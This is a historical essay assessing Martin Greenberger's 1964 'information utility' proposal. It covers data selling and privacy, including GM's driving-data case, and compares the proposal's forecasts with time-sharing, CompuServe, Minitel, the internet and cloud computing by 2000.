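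On 6 May 2010, in markets largely run by computers, the Dow fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. American regulators traced the worst of the fall to one investment company's program for selling $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program set its selling speed by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Some economists dispute how much this one program mattered, but the crash shows that automated trading can cause its own kind of instability.

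The financial crisis of 2008 fits Greenberger's theory best, because excessive borrowing was central to it. However, most of the dangerous debt was in mortgages and short-term loans between financial companies, not in loans for buying shares. A credit exchange that covered all this debt might have given regulators an earlier warning. They would still have had to judge which loans were bad and be willing to restrict lending while house prices were rising and almost everyone was making money.

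### Selling the records

Each of these services would leave a record, and Greenberger thought the utility could sell the information in these records. When people shopped, for example, it could charge for handling the payment and then sell information about what they had bought. Researchers could order a study from the utility's files instead of conducting expensive door-to-door surveys. Companies and governments could use the same information for planning, and some of it might go directly into systems that regulated the economy.

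This could make the service cheaper for customers. If a payment costs the utility five cents to handle and the data is worth two cents, competition might bring the fee down to three. But the customer gives up some privacy, and Greenberger did not ask whether customers should be able to refuse. He admitted that his plan for markets and credit might sound "more than a bit Orwellian", then turned to its "enormous" potential for good. In Computers and Automation he added that people with "the authority to see" the electronic records would have easy access to them and others would have none. He did not explain who would grant that authority, or whether a buyer of the data could have it.

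Congress was discussing similar questions by July 1966, when a House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey held hearings on computers and privacy. Social scientists and government advisers had proposed a National Data Center to combine statistical records from many federal agencies. Like Greenberger, who wanted studies from the utility's files, they hoped to get better research out of existing information. Critics worried that the government would take information people had given for one purpose and use it for another. Removing names would not fully solve this, because the centre needed some way to identify people to match their records across agencies. The government never built the centre.

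Commercial records received less attention. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment found that consumers were worried about financial privacy but that the subject was not high on Congress's agenda. The office thought this might change if the press reported enough abuses.

Press reports did lead to action in a recent case about driving records. General Motors collected data through a feature called OnStar Smart Driver, including how often people sped or braked hard. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) recounts that a *New York Times* investigation found the company was selling this data without customers' consent. Data brokers could pass it to insurers, who could raise premiums for drivers they considered risky. General Motors ended the program less than two months after the *Times* article.

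In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a complaint alleging that General Motors had used a misleading sign-up process and had not clearly told customers that it collected and sold data about their driving behaviour and precise location. The company settled. The final order of January 2026 bars it from giving certain data to consumer reporting agencies, which include the brokers that supply insurers. General Motors must also give drivers clearer information and more choice about what it collects.

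Greenberger's 1965 rule would not have prevented any of this, because it protects records from outsiders and General Motors was selling data from its own files. The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study gave an insurer much the same information, but they had agreed to plug in the device and knew it could affect their premiums.

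## How was the essay received, and how well did it forecast the online world of 2000?

After May 1964, many people wrote about selling computing like electricity, but it is hard to show that they got the idea from Greenberger. The clearest trace of the essay is at his own school at MIT, where Lee Selwyn titled a 1966 article "The Information Utility", using Greenberger's term.

The essay may also have influenced Western Union, the telegraph company. In March 1965, ten months after it appeared, an executive there proposed creating "a nationwide information utility". *Cloud computing, circa 1965*, a post on the technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, quotes the plan at length. The executive compared computers to the turbines in power stations, because larger ones did the work more cheaply, and hoped to serve banks, department stores, hospitals and the general public. The plan resembles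 the essay, even in using the less common name. But the quoted passages do not mention Greenberger, and a company that already considered itself a public utility could easily have come up with the name itself. Jason Scott wrote in *The Coming Information Utility, Now Gone and Everywhere* that the plan came true in many ways, though not for Western Union.

Robert Fano, the director of Project MAC, probably knew of Greenberger's ideas but did not cite them. In late 1965, he and Edward David of Bell Telephone Laboratories gave a conference paper about bringing computing to everyone, *Some Thoughts About the Social Implications of Accessible Computing*. They imagined a program that would help people with their income tax by asking questions in sequence and skipping any that earlier answers had made irrelevant. Their only reference was to a book by the pollster George Gallup. *The Computer Utility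 and the Community* (Fano, 1967) had four references, but none was to Greenberger or McCarthy, although Fano had summarised McCarthy's 1961 lecture on the "community utility". Fano evidently did not use references to record where the idea came from, so we can infer little about Greenberger's influence from the missing citations.

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, was interested in communication costs. In *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967), he argued that computing was getting cheaper so quickly that telephone lines had become the main limit on sharing a computer. American rules let a large company combine its traffic on one expensive line but prevented separate customers from doing the same. Baran wanted to remove this advantage, license computer professionals to protect privacy, and let different systems exchange information freely. In an expanded version, *Communication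 Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (1968), he reported that communication made up more than half the cost of some planned systems. Greenberger had treated the existing lines mainly as an expense the utility could avoid.

In *The Manager and the Moron*, the management writer Peter Drucker (1967) drew a different conclusion about business from the comparison with electricity. He thought the computer was like a power station, and that most of the money would come from the new appliances it made possible. The Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill had already written a book about computing as a utility, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966), which History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* presents as an early forecast of the cloud. So many people made the same comparison that a resemblance to Greenberger's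 essay is weak evidence that someone had read it.

### Why it had not reached the home

In a 1970 conference paper, McCarthy (1972) wrote that visionaries had often proposed giving every home a terminal connected to a shared computer that would hold books, newspapers, catalogues and airline schedules. He explained that nobody had built such a system because it cost too much.

McCarthy did not name the visionaries. In notes he added in 2000, he admitted that he had been the main one and that Licklider was another. He had implied that there were many more in the vague hope of starting a bandwagon. Mentioning Greenberger, who had made a similar proposal in a national magazine, would have helped with that. The omission may partly reflect McCarthy's concern for his own claim to these ideas, but it still suggests that the essay had not made much impression on him.

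McCarthy's figures show how far away the home market was. A display terminal that worked over a phone line cost about $10,000, roughly what a typical American family earned in a year. An ordinary line took 20 seconds to send one typed page. Storing that page on IBM's newest disk would cost 3 cents a month, or $9 a month for a 300-page book. Storage was getting cheaper quickly, since Fano had put the cost at 11 cents a page in 1967. McCarthy expected an adequate terminal to cost $500 to $1,000 by 1975, but later conceded that this had taken longer.

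Home computers were selling well by the time McCarthy returned to the subject in the 1980s. In *Home Terminals Revisited*, McCarthy (1987) concluded that he had been right to expect people to use them mainly for communication and information rather than computation. This also supports Greenberger's decision to include stored information in the utility.

### Was it as common as the telephone?

Greenberger closed by forecasting that online service might be as common by 2000 as telephone service was in 1964. The census found telephones in about 78% of American homes in 1960 and 87% in 1970, so the figure for 1964 was probably a little over 80%. In August 2000, a Census Bureau survey found internet access in about 42% of households, roughly half the level he forecast. The share had risen from 26% at the end of 1998, but growth soon slowed. It did not pass 80% until about 2016, so by this measure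 the forecast was about sixteen years too early.

Even counting use at work and school, about 44% of Americans aged three and over used the internet in August 2000, far below the telephone figure. But Greenberger had also predicted that computing would reach offices and classrooms, and many institutions were well ahead of households. In the autumn of 2000, 98% of American public schools and 77% of their classrooms had internet access. The forecast was about right for schools, although most of the pupils' families were probably not much more likely than other households to be online.

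Greenberger had also specified that an information utility would provide the service commercially. Most internet providers in 2000 sold little more than a connection. America Online was closer to what he meant, because it also supplied its own news, shopping, discussion groups and software. It had more than 20 million subscribers that year, equal to about a fifth of US households, although some subscribers were abroad.

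### One utility or many networks

CompuServe resembled Greenberger's utility even more closely. It started in Ohio in 1969 as a time-sharing company and opened a service for owners of home computers ten years later. One of Carr's readers on Rough Type recalled that the home service was simply a way to use the computers and network after the business customers had gone home. If so, CompuServe had found a good solution to the peak-load problem, since households wanted the service in the evening, when the equipment would otherwise have been idle.

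Telephone and newspaper companies tried a simpler system called videotex, which sent pages of text and basic graphics to a television or an inexpensive terminal. The American newspaper company Knight-Ridder opened a videotex service, Viewtron, in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986 after losing about $50 million. France's Minitel did much better. The state telephone company gave terminals to its subscribers, who used them to look up telephone numbers, book train tickets and exchange messages. McCarthy had warned in 1970 against services of "limited scope" that nobody could later expand, and in notes he wrote in 2000 he gave Minitel as an example of such a service.

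The internet joined networks that belonged to many organisations. Any computer that followed the common rules for addressing and forwarding data could exchange data with any other. A customer of one provider could therefore read pages stored on another company's computer, or publish pages for that company's customers to read.

Greenberger asked whether there would be one utility or many, but not whether the customers of one could reach the customers of another. Fano did consider this. He thought people would want to deal with all their banks and shops through the system, and that this wouldn't require a single company, because systems run by different companies could be connected so that they looked like one network to the customer. Banks already worked this way, since a customer could deposit a check from one bank into an account at another. Fano's idea is much closer to the internet than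 anything in Greenberger's essay.

### The services on his list

Most of the services Greenberger listed existed in some form by 2000, but many were still rare or incomplete. Americans could shop from home by computer, but online sales were only about 1% of retail sales. Libraries had put their catalogues online, but not most of their books. McCarthy complained in May 2000 that readers still could not get the books they wanted unless they were among about 11,000 in a free online catalogue. He was more satisfied with computer-based teaching, where he thought his own predictions had come true.

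Medical systems took longer. In a 2008 survey, only about 9% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic record system. Design and editing by computer were common by 2000, as the essay had forecast, but architects and editors mostly ran the programs on their own machines instead of through a utility.

Greenberger also expected subscribers to use one another's programs for a fee. Users at MIT were soon doing this without the fee. Fano reported that more than half of their system's commands, which numbered about 100, came from programs written by users. An editorial board reviewed new submissions, much as a journal does. The owner of a file could share it with named people, with everyone, or with "everybody but Joe", and the average user had 27 links to other people's files. Programmers at the time seldom used each other's work, but Fano thought time-sharing had made exchanging programs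 so easy that people were willing to spend extra effort making theirs useful to others.

Greenberger suggested that independent companies could write programs and collect royalties through the utility. Apple's App Store, which opened in 2008, works similarly. Developers set a price, and Apple collects the payment and usually keeps a commission. The main difference is that the programs run on the customer's own phone.

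### What he left out

The essay does not mention electronic mail. Greenberger's subscribers could share programs and facilities, but he did not describe them writing to each other. Users of MIT's time-sharing system could exchange messages by 1965, and Fano thought communication between people was one of the main purposes of a shared computer.

Greenberger also did not foresee that the utility's subscribers would write much of what other people read, although he expected the utility to sell information about them. In 1970, McCarthy wrote that once storing a text and making it available cost very little, even a high school student could compete with *The New Yorker*, given enough talent and some recommendations. Readers would pay for each item instead of buying a whole magazine, and could ask whether anyone had filed a reply to an article they doubted. McCarthy also thought that unwanted advertisements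 would disappear because readers would screen them out with programs, but admitted thirty years later that this had not really happened.

This kind of publishing existed before the internet. Logic, a technology magazine, describes Community Memory, a system that a group in San Francisco started in August 1973. Anyone could walk into a record shop in Berkeley and use a teletype terminal connected by telephone to a time-sharing computer. Users posted notices with the command ADD and searched them with FIND. People arranged shared car journeys, bands advertised concerts and poets published their work. The equipment was similar to what Greenberger used at MIT, so his omission probably had more to do with his interest in banks, insurers and other businesses than with the technology of 1964.

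Neither Greenberger nor McCarthy foresaw the personal computer. Greenberger expected terminals to become more specialised, with a central computer still doing most of the computing. Instead, people bought general-purpose computers, which helped to end commercial time-sharing. About 51% of American households had a computer in August 2000, including some that were not online. Those that were online could do much of their computing on their own machines and use the network mainly to reach other people and information.

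### Later readings

Cloud computing has given readers a new reason to look at the essay. In the comments on another Rough Type post, one reader credited Greenberger with pointing to the cloud twenty years before the computer industry adopted the slogan "The Network Is The Computer". Another called the cloud "timesharing on servers". Carr replied that, as far as he could remember, the old time-sharing networks had not been connected to one another, a difference he considered "kind of a big change".

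A third reader objected that public networks such as Telenet had connected many of the systems. That was true by the later 1970s, but Telenet did not open until 1975, so Carr's point holds for the systems Greenberger knew. Even after companies could use the same network, their services often stayed separate. CompuServe's customers, for example, could not exchange mail with internet users until 1989.

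The cloud also differs from Greenberger's utility, which would sell its services directly to families as well as to businesses. Today a family watching films online may depend on rented cloud computers, but it usually pays the film company and may not know who owns the computers.

Logic describes Greenberger as wanting a utility that was "both public and national", but he left both points open. He wrote that the public-utility format "may still prove to be the best answer", but in the next sentence he called the case for private competition "very persuasive". Logic also gives universal access and fair prices as reasons for regulation, but Greenberger gave neither reason.

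The magazine is more convincing about Greenberger's hopes for managing the economy, but it exaggerates when it says he expected computers to set the Federal Reserve's interest rate, which the essay never mentions.

Alexander Mirowski, in *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again* (2017), questions whether the United States has ever had a true computer utility. The term had no precise definition even in the mid-1960s, and it is still unclear when people apply it to the cloud. If a utility must be a regulated company with controlled prices and a duty to serve everyone, American computing companies have not qualified, because the FCC left data processing unregulated. Greenberger's idea was broader and included unregulated private businesses. By that standard, CompuServe was an information utility from 1979.
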